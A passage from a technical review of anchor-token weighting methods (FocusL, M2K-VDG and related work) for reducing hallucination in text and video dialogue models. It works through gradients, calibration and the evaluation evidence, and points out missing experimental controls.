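The constant λ keeps the weight finite at a similarity of 1. The weight is 1 when the similarity equals λ and higher when the similarity exceeds it. With λ at 0.01, almost any positive similarity gives a token a weight above 1. With λ at 0.7, the largest value Deng and colleagues tried, the similarity must exceed 0.7. The highest possible weight is then 1.36, and a token with no similarity gets 0.47. The researchers describe a larger λ as making the weights smoother, but it also lowers all of them, so many tokens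 end up with a flatter softmax than in ordinary training.

Xiao and colleagues' CAL first clamps the scores, replacing anything below 1 with 1 and anything above 5 with 5. It then averages each clamped score with those of the two neighbouring tokens and divides each average by the sum of the averages over the whole answer. Tan and colleagues' CMO uses the same steps with limits of 0.05 and 0.5. The upper limit prevents a few tokens from taking most of the weight. The lower limit keeps the model learning from every token, since a weight of zero would remove a token from the loss.

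The lower limit also sets tokens that contradict the image to the same minimum as tokens unrelated to it. A false label therefore keeps some weight, but before the averaging it has no more than "a" or "the".

Averaging over neighbours spreads a token's high score to the tokens beside it. Suppose one token scores 5 and the tokens around it score 1. The average for that token is (1 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3, or 2.33, and each of its two neighbours also gets 2.33. The weights can no longer be used to tell which of the three tokens depends on the image, and the anchor's advantage over the rest of the answer drops from 5 times to 2.33 times. This may help with a name such as "Nintendo", whose middle pieces score low, but it also favours any word next to an anchor.

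In CAL and CMO, the weights within an answer add up to 1, so neither method can give one answer more total weight than another. A single-token answer gets a weight of 1, and therefore the ordinary loss, however much the answer depends on the image. In M2K-VDG, the same answer would get a weight of 2.

Shen and colleagues apply a softmax to the scores themselves:

anchor weight = N × exp(τ × score) ÷ sum of exp(τ × score) over the answer

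Shen and colleagues first set negative scores to zero, which emphasises image-positive tokens. To emphasise image-negative tokens instead, they reverse the signs before this step. The scores then lie between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.5, so the largest weight is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the smallest. Multiplying by N keeps the average weight at 1, so the loss stays roughly the same size. They never let the weight of the token that ends the answer fall below 1, because reducing it too far could change the length of the model's answers.

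The next table applies these formulas to an invented caption, "A gleaming red bus beside a dog", for a picture without a dog. The CAL and CMO weights are multiplied by seven, the number of tokens, so that 1 means ordinary training in every column. For the first and last tokens, the average covers only the two tokens available.

| Label token | M2K-VDG | CAL | CMO | Shen et al., image-positive | Shen et al., image-negative |
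|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| gleaming | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| red | 1.28 | 1.49 | 1.96 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| bus | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.96 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| beside | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| a | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| dog | 1.48 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.49 |

CMO produces the strongest contrast, giving "red" seven times the weight of "a". In CAL, "beside" gets slightly more weight than "gleaming" because it is next to "bus". M2K-VDG gives the most weight to "dog", the false label, because its score ignores the sign of the change. Shen and colleagues' image-negative weights also favour "dog", but by design. The M2K-VDG weights can't be compared directly with the others because they multiply the logits instead of the loss.

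### What each use of the weight does to the gradient

An optimiser changes the model according to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The gradient reaches the parameters through the logits, so the two uses of a weight can be compared there. Let z be the vector of logits at one position, and let the target be a vector with 1 for the label token and 0 for every other token. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) derives the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

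ordinary gradient = softmax(z) − target

The label token's entry is negative, so training raises its logit. The other entries are positive, so training lowers theirs.

Loss multiplication scales the whole gradient by the weight w:

gradient with loss multiplication = w × (softmax(z) − target)

For logit sharpening, the loss is

−ln softmax(wz) at the label token = −w × (logit of label) + ln(sum of exp(w × logit of j) over all tokens j)

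The derivative of the left-hand term is −w for the label token and 0 for the others. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to the logit of token k is w × exp(w × logit of k) ÷ sum of exp(w × logit of j), which is w times the sharpened probability of k. Together they give

gradient with logit sharpening = w × (softmax(wz) − target)

*Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression for a classifier whose logits all have the same multiplier. The derivation treats w as a constant, which is correct for Liu and colleagues, whose weights come from models they trained earlier, and for Xiao and colleagues, who compute their scores without gradients.

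The two formulas differ only inside the brackets, where sharpening uses the sharpened probabilities. In the red bus example, the logits for "red", "yellow" and "blue" are 2, 1 and 0. A weight of 2 acts like a temperature of 0.5, which raises the probability of "red" from 0.665 to 0.867 and lowers that of "yellow" from 0.245 to 0.117. The table gives the size of the gradient on the label token's logit.

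| | Loss if "red" is the label | Gradient on "red" | Loss if "yellow" is the label | Gradient on "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| Logit sharpening | 0.14 | 0.27 | 2.14 | 1.77 |
| Loss multiplication | 0.82 | 0.67 | 2.82 | 1.51 |

If the label is "red", which the model already favours, sharpening with a weight of 2 reduces both the loss and the gradient, so the model learns less from this token than it would in ordinary training. If the label is "yellow", sharpening more than doubles the gradient, whereas multiplying the loss by 2 doubles the gradient for either label.

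The pattern is clearer with only two candidate tokens, again with a weight of 2.

| Probability of the label token | Ordinary gradient | Logit sharpening | Loss multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Sharpening increases the gradient when the label's probability is below 0.71 and reduces it when the probability is higher. The crossover is at 0.78 for weights just above 1 and at 0.62 for a weight of 5. For very unlikely labels, the two uses of the weight are almost equivalent, because the expression in brackets is already close to its maximum size of 1.

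Sharpening therefore concentrates training on anchor tokens that the model still gets wrong. Suppose a model has learned to answer "yes" from the video with a probability of 0.95, and "no" is the only alternative. With a weight of 2, sharpening cuts the gradient from 0.05 to 0.006. This may be a sensible use of training, since the model has little left to learn about that answer. But sharpening also makes Liu and colleagues' method favour difficult tokens among those with high weights, although they designed their second score to exclude difficulty.

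Sharpening also changes which wrong answers training suppresses most. If the label is "yellow", ordinary training pushes down the logit of "red" with a gradient of 0.67 and that of "blue" with 0.09. Loss multiplication doubles these to 1.33 and 0.18. Sharpening gives 1.73 for "red" and 0.03 for "blue", so nearly all the downward push falls on the most likely wrong answer. This favors sharpening when hallucination comes from the language prior, because the word to suppress is then the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

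### Does sharpening raise the loss of relevant tokens?

FocusL's formula multiplies the logits by the weight, so a high weight raises the loss of a token related to the passage only if the model predicts that token badly enough. Deng and colleagues instead describe the formula as scaling the loss directly, up for these tokens and down for the rest. At the maximum weight of 5.6, the formula would lower the loss at "red" from 0.41 to 0.004 and raise the loss at "yellow" from 1.41 to 5.60. At weights this large, training almost ignores anchor tokens that the model clearly ranks first and strongly corrects the others.

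Their evidence fits this account. They plot the losses for one response at the start of training, when the model still predicts many passage-related words badly. After weighting, these words have larger losses than the others, and the losses of unrelated words shrink. A weight slightly above 1 reduces the loss of an easy word, and many of the unrelated words are probably easy. Weights below 1 cannot explain the smaller losses, because the linear formula gives a weight of at least 1 for any similarity of zero or more.

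The total loss in FocusL starts above that of ordinary training and then follows almost the same curve. Deng and colleagues attribute the higher initial loss to a larger adjustment of the model's focus early in training. A simpler explanation is that sharpening raises the loss of badly predicted tokens, which are more common at the beginning.

For weights close to 1, there is a simple rule for whether the loss rises or falls. It depends on the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the loss the model would have on average if the label were drawn from its own predicted probabilities:

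sharpened loss ≈ ordinary loss + (w − 1) × (ordinary loss − entropy)

The entropy in the bus example is 0.83. Slight sharpening lowers the loss at "red", which is 0.41, and raises the loss at "yellow", which is 1.41. It raises a relevant token's loss only if that loss is above the entropy, which is the loss expected under the model's own predicted distribution.

This approximation applies to most tokens in M2K-VDG, whose weights are usually small. The average weight in an eight-token answer is 1.125. At that weight, sharpening raises the gradient at "red" by 1%, from 0.335 to 0.338, and at "yellow" by 15%, from 0.755 to 0.870. By contrast, multiplying the loss by the same weight would raise both gradients by 12.5%.

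The average weight probably matters little. Deng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, so multiplying every loss by the same constant leaves the updates almost unchanged. Training depends more on how the weights differ between tokens and, for sharpening, on how they change the shape of the gradient.

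### The exact link between the two losses

The two losses differ by a term that does not depend on which token is the label:

sharpened loss = w × ordinary loss + ln(sum of (probability of j)^w over all tokens j)

In the bus example, the squares of the three probabilities add up to 0.511, whose logarithm is −0.67. Subtracting 0.67 from the multiplied losses of 0.82 and 2.82 gives the sharpened losses of 0.14 and 2.14, allowing for rounding. For any weight above 1, the extra term is negative, or zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, so sharpening never gives a larger loss than multiplication.

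Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) derived this relation in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. They trained one network to classify the pixels of street scenes, separate individual objects and estimate depth, and wanted it to learn how much weight to give each task. For classification, they divided the logits by a noise parameter σ², which corresponds to a weight of w = 1/σ². They then replaced the extra term with ln σ, so that instead of sharpening the logits, they could multiply the loss and add a penalty that depends only on σ. The replacement is exact when w is 1. At w = 2 in the bus example, it gives −0.35 instead of −0.67.

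In their derivation, sharpening the logits with a large weight amounts to assuming that the label has little noise. That is reasonable for "red" in a carefully checked caption, but a label that depends on the image can still be unreliable. In the invented caption, M2K-VDG would treat "dog" as the least noisy word, although it is the only false one. Kendall and colleagues also learn each task's noise during training, whereas Liu and colleagues fix the weights in advance from the dependence scores.

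### The weights disappear when the model is used

Anchor weights depend on the label token, which is unknown when a model generates an answer. A model trained with sharpened logits therefore generates text from unsharpened logits.

Suppose the correct next word is "red" in 80% of similar cases and "yellow" in 20%, with no way to tell the cases apart. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2. With logit sharpening, the loss is lowest when the sharpened probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The unsharpened probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2 each raised to the power 1/w and divided by their sum. This gives 0.77 and 0.23 for w = 1.125, 0.67 and 0.33 for w = 2, and 0.56 and 0.44 for FocusL's maximum of 5.6.

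The flattening can be worse when many unlikely tokens compete with a likely one. Suppose "red" is correct 90% of the time and the other 10% is split evenly among 1,000 other tokens. A model that fitted this distribution perfectly would give "red" a probability of 0.77 in use with a weight of 1.125, but only 0.09 with a weight of 2. This case is extreme, since no real model fits the training distribution perfectly and real alternatives are not equally likely.

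How much the mismatch matters depends on how the model chooses its words:

- **Greedy choice** always takes the most probable token. Multiplying all the logits at a position by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so flattening alone has no effect.
- **Sampling** draws tokens according to their probabilities, so a flatter distribution makes unlikely words appear more often. Deng and colleagues use nucleus sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, here 60%. In the 80–20 example, "red" reaches that share alone for weights up to 3.4, so the model never says "yellow". At a weight of 5.6, both words qualify, and it says "yellow" 44% of the time.
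- **Beam search** keeps several partial answers and compares the products of their probabilities. Liu and colleagues keep six. Suppose one answer starts with a word of probability 0.8 and continues with one of 0.4, and another starts with 0.2 and continues with 0.9. The products are 0.32 and 0.18. If training with a weight of 2 has flattened only the choice of starting word, to 0.67 and 0.33, they become 0.27 and 0.30, and the other answer wins.

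Lowering the temperature during generation would partly correct the flattening, but no single temperature can correct it fully because the weights differ from token to token.

A bias also affects both uses of the weight, because in practice different labels at the same position can have different weights. The examples above assume that they have the same weight. Suppose that after "The bus is" the reference answers continue with "very" 80% of the time and "red" 20% of the time. "Very" doesn't depend on the picture, so "red" may get a higher weight. The table gives the probabilities of "very" and "red" that minimise each loss.

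| Labels with a weight of 2 | Loss multiplication | Logit sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| both | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| "red" only | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.63 and 0.37 |
| "very" only | 0.89 and 0.11 | 0.76 and 0.24 |

With loss multiplication, the learned probability of each word is proportional to its frequency times its weight. Equal weights cancel out, but if anchor words have larger weights, the model uses them more often than the reference answers do. Sharpening the softmax causes both this bias and the flattening.

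The bias can change even the token that greedy decoding picks. If the frequencies were 60% for "very" and 40% for "red", and only "red" had a weight of 2, the model would learn to give "red" a probability of 0.57 under loss multiplication and 0.55 under sharpening. Such a model names visible details more readily, which may be the purpose of the method, but it also has more chances to name something that is not there.

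Neither problem arises when the input fully determines the next word. If every bus that looks like this one is red, all the losses are lowest when the model gives "red" a probability of 1, and sharpening only makes the model stop learning sooner. With two candidate words and a weight of 2, for example, a sharpened probability of 0.99 in training corresponds to a probability of 0.91 when the model is used. The distortion is therefore likely to be greatest in open-ended descriptions, where many continuations are correct, and smallest in short factual answers.

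### Calibration and focal loss

A flatter distribution can be better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often the model is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) shows that classifiers can become overconfident as ordinary training continues and they begin to overfit. Dividing the logits by a suitable temperature after training flattens the predictions and corrects much of this overconfidence. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, note that the best temperature after ordinary training is often between 1.5 and 3. Training with sharpened logits likewise makes the model less confident in use.

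Komisarenko and Kull study a related method, the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the label and γ sets the strength. At γ = 2, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.05 if the label is "red" and from 1.41 to 0.80 if it is "yellow". The loss for "yellow" is then 18 times the loss for "red", compared with 15 times for logit sharpening with a weight of 2 and 3.5 times for ordinary training or loss multiplication. The effect of the focal loss is therefore closer to that of logit sharpening, even though its formula looks like loss multiplication.

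They prove that the focal loss is equivalent to making the predictions more confident and then applying a proper loss, meaning one that is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. Logit sharpening has the same structure, with cross-entropy as the proper loss. For two classes, the focal loss's confidence-raising step is almost the same as multiplying the logits by 0.95γ + 0.85, which is 2.75 at γ = 2. In their example, where the correct probability is 0.8, a model trained with this focal loss learns about 0.62, and the formula for logit sharpening gives the same figure at a weight of 2.75. The match is less close with three or four classes.

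According to Komisarenko and Kull, focal loss often improves calibration because it makes models underconfident on the training data, which offsets their tendency to be overconfident on new data. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained with focal loss needed little further correction, since the best temperature was often close to 1. Logit sharpening could have the same benefit, but this evidence comes from classifiers that choose among a fixed set of classes, and focal loss does not single out anchor tokens. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured calibration.

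### A constant temperature can change results by itself

Agarwala and colleagues studied networks trained with every logit multiplied by the same constant, β. Early in training, while changes are small, networks with different β learn in the same way if they start with the same multiplied logits and have the same product of learning rate and β². One factor of β comes from the gradient, and the other comes from multiplying the change in each raw logit by β before the softmax. Doubling β is therefore like quadrupling the learning rate at this stage. The equivalence eventually breaks down, and it does so sooner for small β.

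The choice of β affected accuracy on new data, and the best value varied between networks and tasks. A ResNet-50 image classifier reached 77.4% on ImageNet with β = 0.3, compared with 76.5% for the standard version. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, one type of network did best with β near 10 when it used batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and near 0.01 without it. In a text classification task, average results were best near β = 1. Many of the gains came from flattening the softmax during training, whereas anchor weights above 1 sharpen it. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) also reports a benefit from flattening: image classifiers trained at high temperatures became much more robust to certain attacks that alter the image to cause errors.

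A measurement by Agarwala and colleagues supports the concern about a mismatch between training and use. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the multiplied logits ended training at about the same size for a wide range of β. Networks trained with a larger β must therefore have learned smaller raw logits, and would make flatter predictions without the multiplier. The same may not hold for anchor weights, because a network can compensate more easily for a constant multiplier than for one that varies by token.

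These results also suggest that any improvement on MUSIC-AVQA could come from the temperature rather than the emphasis on anchor tokens. With one-word answers, M2K-VDG gives nearly every word a weight of 2, which is close to training with β = 2 throughout. Training the same model with a fixed weight of 2 and no dependence scores would test this.

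## Tests of logit sharpening in text, video and audio dialogue

Two experiments have tested whether logit sharpening reduces hallucination. FocusL trained a model to base its replies on a Wikipedia passage, and M2K-VDG trained models to answer questions about videos. Both report better scores than with ordinary training. FocusL's evaluation includes checks of whether the replies agree with the passage, but M2K-VDG reports only overlap metrics and answer accuracy, which can improve without any fall in hallucination.

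### Replies based on a Wikipedia passage

Deng and colleagues trained T5-base, a small text model, on two datasets of conversations. In the 22,311 conversations of Wizard of Wikipedia, one person discusses a topic and can consult Wikipedia passages, while the other asks questions without seeing them. Many of the replies contain claims that the passages do not support. FaithDial is a smaller dataset of 5,649 conversations, whose makers corrected more than 80% of the original replies to agree with the passages.

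Three of the automatic measures compare the model's reply with the passage. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning using vectors from a language model, and F1 measures word overlap. Q² generates questions from the reply, answers them from the passage, and checks whether the answers match. BLEU compares the reply with the reference reply. The table gives the FaithDial results, including those for CTRL, a rival method that adds codes to T5's input to keep its replies close to the passage.

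| Measure | T5, ordinary training | CTRL | FocusL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with the passage | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| F1 with the passage | 59.2 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Q² F1 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.25 |
| BLEU with the reference reply | 10.3 | 10.4 | 11.6 |

The first two rows are partly circular because FocusL gives more weight to words whose vectors resemble the passage, and BERTScore and F1 give higher scores to replies that resemble the passage. A false reply can still score well. If the passage reads "The 1997 broadcast spread cheerleading abroad" and the reply is "The 1998 broadcast spread cheerleading abroad", five of the six words match, so F1 is 83%.

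A result in the same paper also suggests that BERTScore rewards copying. When Deng and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller parts of Wizard of Wikipedia, they expected BERTScore to fall, but all three methods came close to their best score with only a sixteenth of the data. Repeating the experiment gave the same result. They suggest that T5 and CTRL, when trained on little data, copy from the passage at the expense of fluency.

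Q² is a better test because it would compare answers to the question of when the broadcast took place, and 1998 and 1997 would not match. FocusL's gain on Q² is smaller, at 2.85 points over T5 and 0.85 over CTRL. Deng and colleagues mark the gains in BERTScore, F1 and BLEU as statistically significant, but not the gain in Q². Still, Q² F1 also rose on Wizard of Wikipedia, from 69.1 to 71.4 for topics that occur in the training data and from 67.1 to 69.1 for new topics. Together with the gain over T5, these increases are unlikely to be pure chance.

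Deng and colleagues conclude that FocusL helps more on new topics. This is true compared with CTRL, which does worse than plain T5 on new topics. But FocusL's gain over plain T5 is slightly smaller on new topics than on familiar ones.

Human ratings also avoid the circularity. Three people rated replies to 100 dialogues from 1 (unacceptable) through 3 (moderate) to 5 (perfect). Average faithfulness was 2.80 for T5, 2.98 for CTRL and 3.11 for FocusL. The improvement is statistically significant, but the replies are still close to "moderate". Informativeness rose from 3.23 to 3.44, so FocusL did not become more faithful just by saying less. Fluency barely changed, at 3.62 for T5 and 3.59 for FocusL. The paper does not report agreement between the raters, and it names FaithDial as the source of the dialogues in one place and Wizard of Wikipedia in another.

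### Which weights worked for FocusL

Deng and colleagues took the T5 and CTRL scores on FaithDial from the paper that introduced the dataset, so some of the differences may come from the training set-up. Their ablation, which changes one part of the method at a time, includes their own run without weights. It also compares the three formulas for turning similarity into a weight and several values of λ, the constant that limits the logarithmic weights.

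| Weights | BERTScore | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 57.17 | 11.89 |
| threshold | 0.38 | 52.63 | 9.10 |
| linear | 0.42 | 57.86 | 11.62 |
| logarithmic, λ = 0.01 (FocusL) | 0.51 | 66.11 | 11.65 |
| logarithmic, λ = 0.05 | 0.45 | 61.51 | 11.78 |
| logarithmic, λ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 64.55 | 11.53 |
| logarithmic, λ = 0.2 | 0.44 | 60.88 | 12.08 |
| logarithmic, λ = 0.4 | 0.43 | 60.19 | 12.13 |
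| logarithmic, λ = 0.7 | 0.43 | 60.81 | 12.53 |

Against this baseline, the gain in resemblance to the passage is even larger, but the gain in BLEU disappears. The higher BLEU in the main results therefore probably comes from the set-up and not from the weights, which is consistent with human ratings for fluency that barely changed. The ablation omits Q², the most informative automatic measure on FaithDial, so the Q² results can be compared only with a baseline taken from other work.

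The threshold formula, which doubles the logits of tokens with a similarity of at least 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, did worse than no weighting on all three measures. This is hard to explain. If few tokens reach 0.5, both training and scores should be close to those without weighting. If many do, the formula emphasises much the same tokens as FocusL, with similar weights for similarities around 0.64. Deng and colleagues attribute the result to the choice of threshold, but they report only one. Emphasising passage-related words evidently does not guarantee an improvement, even on measures that favour it.

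The effect of λ is also uneven. F1 drops to 61.5 at λ = 0.05, recovers to 64.6 at 0.1 and drops again to 60.9 at 0.2, although Deng and colleagues describe a gradual decline in faithfulness as λ grows. The weights change smoothly with λ, so chance differences between training runs may account for several points. If so, the linear formula's gain of 0.7 is too small to be good evidence of improvement, while FocusL's gain of 8.9 is probably real.

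With λ at 0.7 (the last row of the table), all but the tokens most similar to the passage get a flatter softmax than in ordinary training. F1 was still 3.6 points higher than without weights, so sharpening itself may not be needed. The benefit could come from the differences in weight between tokens, which remain at this setting, or from the change in overall temperature.

### Questions about videos

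Liu and colleagues built their main model, VideoBART, from BART-base, another small text model. VideoBART receives video and audio features, the earlier dialogue and the question. On AVSD10, the dataset of dialogues about everyday videos, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the anchor tokens. One uses the difficulty score, and the others use counterfactual scores, which measure how a particular input affects the probability of each label token.

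| Source of the anchor weights | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| no weights | 0.384 | 0.987 |
| difficulty | 0.388 | 1.002 |
| question | 0.393 | 1.002 |
| video and audio | 0.390 | 1.007 |
| earlier dialogue | 0.395 | 1.010 |
| video, audio and earlier dialogue | 0.398 | 1.020 |

The full method raised CIDEr by 0.033, or about 3%. Anchors based on the question alone gave the smallest gain and anchors based on all the inputs gave the largest, which Liu and colleagues interpret as evidence that the method needs multimodal anchors. But the question-only anchors still raised CIDEr by 0.015, nearly half the full gain, although they don't measure which words depend on the video. The difficulty score gave the same 0.015 gain.

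Anchors from the earlier text dialogue did slightly better than anchors from the video and audio, and on BLEU-4 even anchors from the question did. The differences are too small to show that text anchors are better, but they offer little support for the idea that the gain comes from better perception of the video and audio. Liu and colleagues did not score video and audio separately, so the table does not show what audio contributes.

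M2K-VDG also beat the earlier systems in the comparison, with a CIDEr of 1.020. The best of them, MSG-BART, scored 1.008 using scene graphs, which list the objects in the video and the relations between them. VideoBART without reweighting scored 0.987, higher than every earlier system except MSG-BART, so much of the advantage over the older systems comes from the model rather than the reweighting.

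### The same weights on other models

Liu and colleagues also applied their method to four other models for dialogue about video. They mark only the VideoGPT baseline as their own reproduction. The baseline scores for the other three models match those in their list of earlier published results.

| Model | CIDEr without weights | CIDEr with weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-trans | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.063 |
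| NLM | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.160 |
| TSF | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0 |
| VideoGPT | 0.937 | 0.970 | 0.033 |
| VideoBART | 0.987 | 1.020 | 0.033 |

The comparisons for VideoGPT and VideoBART are the most reliable because the same team ran both versions of each model. Each model gained 0.033. The much larger gain for NLM may reflect differences between the original training and the new one, so 0.033 is the best estimate of the gain from the weights on this dataset.

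With the method, four of TSF's seven scores fell slightly, two rose slightly and CIDEr stayed the same, although Liu and colleagues write that every baseline improved on every metric. The comparison may be unfair to the method because the baseline is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, while Liu and colleagues seem to present their own version as a single model that matches it. Comparing their version with a single TSF model without weights would show whether the method helped, but they report no such model.

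### Short answers about activities and music

On NExT-OE, the dataset about outdoor activities, M2K-VDG had a WUPS score of 29.16, compared with 28.20 for the best earlier system. WUPS gives partial credit for answers that are close in meaning to the reference, so an answer of "cat" for a video of a dog can earn some credit even though there is no cat in the video.

The questions in MUSIC-AVQA are about musical performances and are grouped by whether they concern the sound, the picture or both. The table compares M2K-VDG with COCA, the earlier system with the best average accuracy.

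| Question | COCA | M2K-VDG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio: counting | 79.94 | 82.39 | +2.45 |
| Audio: comparison | 67.68 | 65.15 | −2.53 |
| Visual: counting | 75.10 | 78.11 | +3.01 |
| Visual: location | 75.43 | 78.12 | +2.69 |
| Audio-visual: existence | 83.50 | 82.49 | −1.01 |
| Audio-visual: counting | 66.63 | 70.75 | +4.12 |
| Audio-visual: location | 69.72 | 64.13 | −5.59 |
| Audio-visual: comparison | 64.12 | 62.49 | −1.63 |
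| Audio-visual: timing | 65.57 | 66.54 | +0.97 |
| Average | 72.33 | 72.87 | +0.54 |

M2K-VDG does better on counting questions in every category but worse on comparison questions, and much worse on location questions that involve both sound and picture. On questions about sound alone, the gain in counting and the loss in comparison nearly cancel out. Liu and colleagues suggest that counting improves because number words depend strongly on the video. They also acknowledge that the method needs a better way to combine sound and picture.

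The explanation for counting is doubtful, because one-word answers all get nearly the same anchor weight whatever their scores, so a number word gets about as much emphasis as "yes" or "left". The pattern could equally come from VideoBART itself. Liu and colleagues report no results for VideoBART without the weighting on either NExT-OE or MUSIC-AVQA, so neither result can be attributed to logit sharpening.

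### What overlap metrics miss

Liu and colleagues treat all these gains as reductions in hallucination. They give two example dialogues, one about sound and one about the picture, but report no direct measure of hallucination and no human ratings.

An overlap metric can be a poor measure of factual accuracy. As an invented example, suppose the reference answer is "yes he takes a sandwich from the fridge" and the video supports it.

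| Model's answer | Correct? | Words shared with the reference | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no he takes a sandwich from the fridge | no | 7 of 8 | 0.84 |
| yes he gets his lunch out of the refrigerator | yes | 3 of 9 | 0 |

The second answer scores zero because it shares no sequence of four words with the reference. Several reference answers would raise its score but would not lower the first answer's. The AVSD test sets described in *Information-Theoretic Text Hallucination Reduction for Video-grounded Dialogue* (2022) have six references for each question. That paper also aimed to reduce hallucination and used overlap metrics, so Liu and colleagues followed the custom of their field.

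*Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (2019), which introduced the dataset, had already avoided BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE because of evidence that they agree poorly with human judgement. It instead had models pick the right answer from 100 candidates. A later study of video dialogue by Imrattanatrai, Asada and colleagues (2025), *A Video-grounded Dialogue Dataset and Metric for Event-driven Activities*, supports this concern. It had three people rate about 900 answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, then compared each metric with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, scaled so that 100 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scored 26 to 43, while metrics that use a language model as the judge scored 62 to 74.

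Overlap metrics also reward a model for matching the style of the reference answers. In the same study, a fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2 scored 11.8 on BLEU and GPT-4o only 6.4, but a language model judged nearly the same share of their answers correct (30.9% and 30.4%). VideoLLaMA2 had learned the usual wording of the answers through fine-tuning. M2K-VDG changes how a model learns the wording of its reference answers, so a gain of 3% could well come from matching their style.

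Imrattanatrai and colleagues did not test CIDEr, the metric on which M2K-VDG gains most. CIDEr gives more weight to rare word sequences, so it should be more sensitive to the specific words that tend to be anchors. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested metrics on FOIL, which pairs each correct caption with a copy where one word is changed to name a wrong object, and measured how often each metric scores the correct caption higher. CIDEr beat the other rule-based metrics by about ten points, though metrics that compare the text with the image did better. This shows that CIDEr can detect a wrong object when the rest of the caption is the same.

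*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* describes a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. A caption with an invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and one without the bench scored 0.54. The study also compared five captioning models after ordinary training and after further training that directly raised CIDEr. CIDEr rose in all five, but CHAIR_S, the share of captions with an invented object, rose in three, stayed the same in one and fell in one. In the model with the largest increase, CIDEr went from 107.6 to 117.2 and CHAIR_S from 8.4% to 13.6%.

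Liu and colleagues did not train on CIDEr, so M2K-VDG is closer to the models with ordinary training. Among those models, hallucination mostly fell as CIDEr rose, from 17.7% of captions for the model with the lowest CIDEr (90.8) to 8.3% for the one with the highest (113.7). M2K-VDG's CIDEr gain is only 3.3 points, which is at best weak evidence of less fabrication.

Human ratings would have been stronger evidence, and the first competition on AVSD had already collected them. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) reports that people rated the winning system's output 22% higher than the baseline's.

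### What answer accuracy misses

Accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA measures factual correctness more directly, since a wrong number or instrument counts as an error however the model phrases it. But it doesn't separate fabrications from omissions. If two violins are playing, the model is marked wrong whether it invents one and answers "three" or misses one and answers "one". M2K-VDG's gains in counting could therefore come from fewer omissions.

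The existence questions come closest to testing for hallucination, and M2K-VDG scored about one point below COCA on them. Even on these questions, a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" count the same.

A model can also answer correctly without using the video or audio. *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA* (2023) found that when a question asks which instrument sounds first, the correct answer is "simultaneously" nearly 80% of the time. *Look, Listen, and Answer* (2024) built a harder version of the test set by rephrasing the questions and separating common answers from rare ones, and found that 13 existing methods generalised poorly. A model that had learned to rely on the video and audio should lose less accuracy than others on the rare answers, but Liu and colleagues report results only on the original test.

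### Controls that are missing

Neither experiment shows that the choice of anchor tokens is what helps. Three further comparisons would be needed.

- **Equal weights with the same average.** This control would multiply the logits of every token in an answer by that answer's average weight, to separate the emphasis on anchor tokens from the effect of a constant multiplier.
- **Shuffled weights.** Each answer would keep its own set of weights, but in random order. This preserves the uneven temperatures and breaks the link between a high weight and a word that depends on the input. If CIDEr still rose to 1.020, the dependence scores would be irrelevant. M2K-VDG's question-only anchors are the closest existing substitute, and they reached 1.002.
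- **Repeated runs.** Liu and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no measure of spread. The differences between their types of anchor are as small as 0.003 CIDEr, which chance could easily produce. Deng and colleagues give significance tests for some results, but those tests may not cover variation between training runs. The full method's F1 was 65.07 in their main results and 66.11 in their ablation.

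A fourth useful comparison would be to apply the same weights to the loss instead of the logits, since neither team tested whether sharpening the logits works better than multiplying the loss. Deng and colleagues trained on FaithDial for ten epochs of about 35 minutes each on a single GPU, or just under six hours. Five runs each of ordinary training, FocusL, equal weights, shuffled weights and loss multiplication would take only about six days on that GPU.

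### Later use of the method

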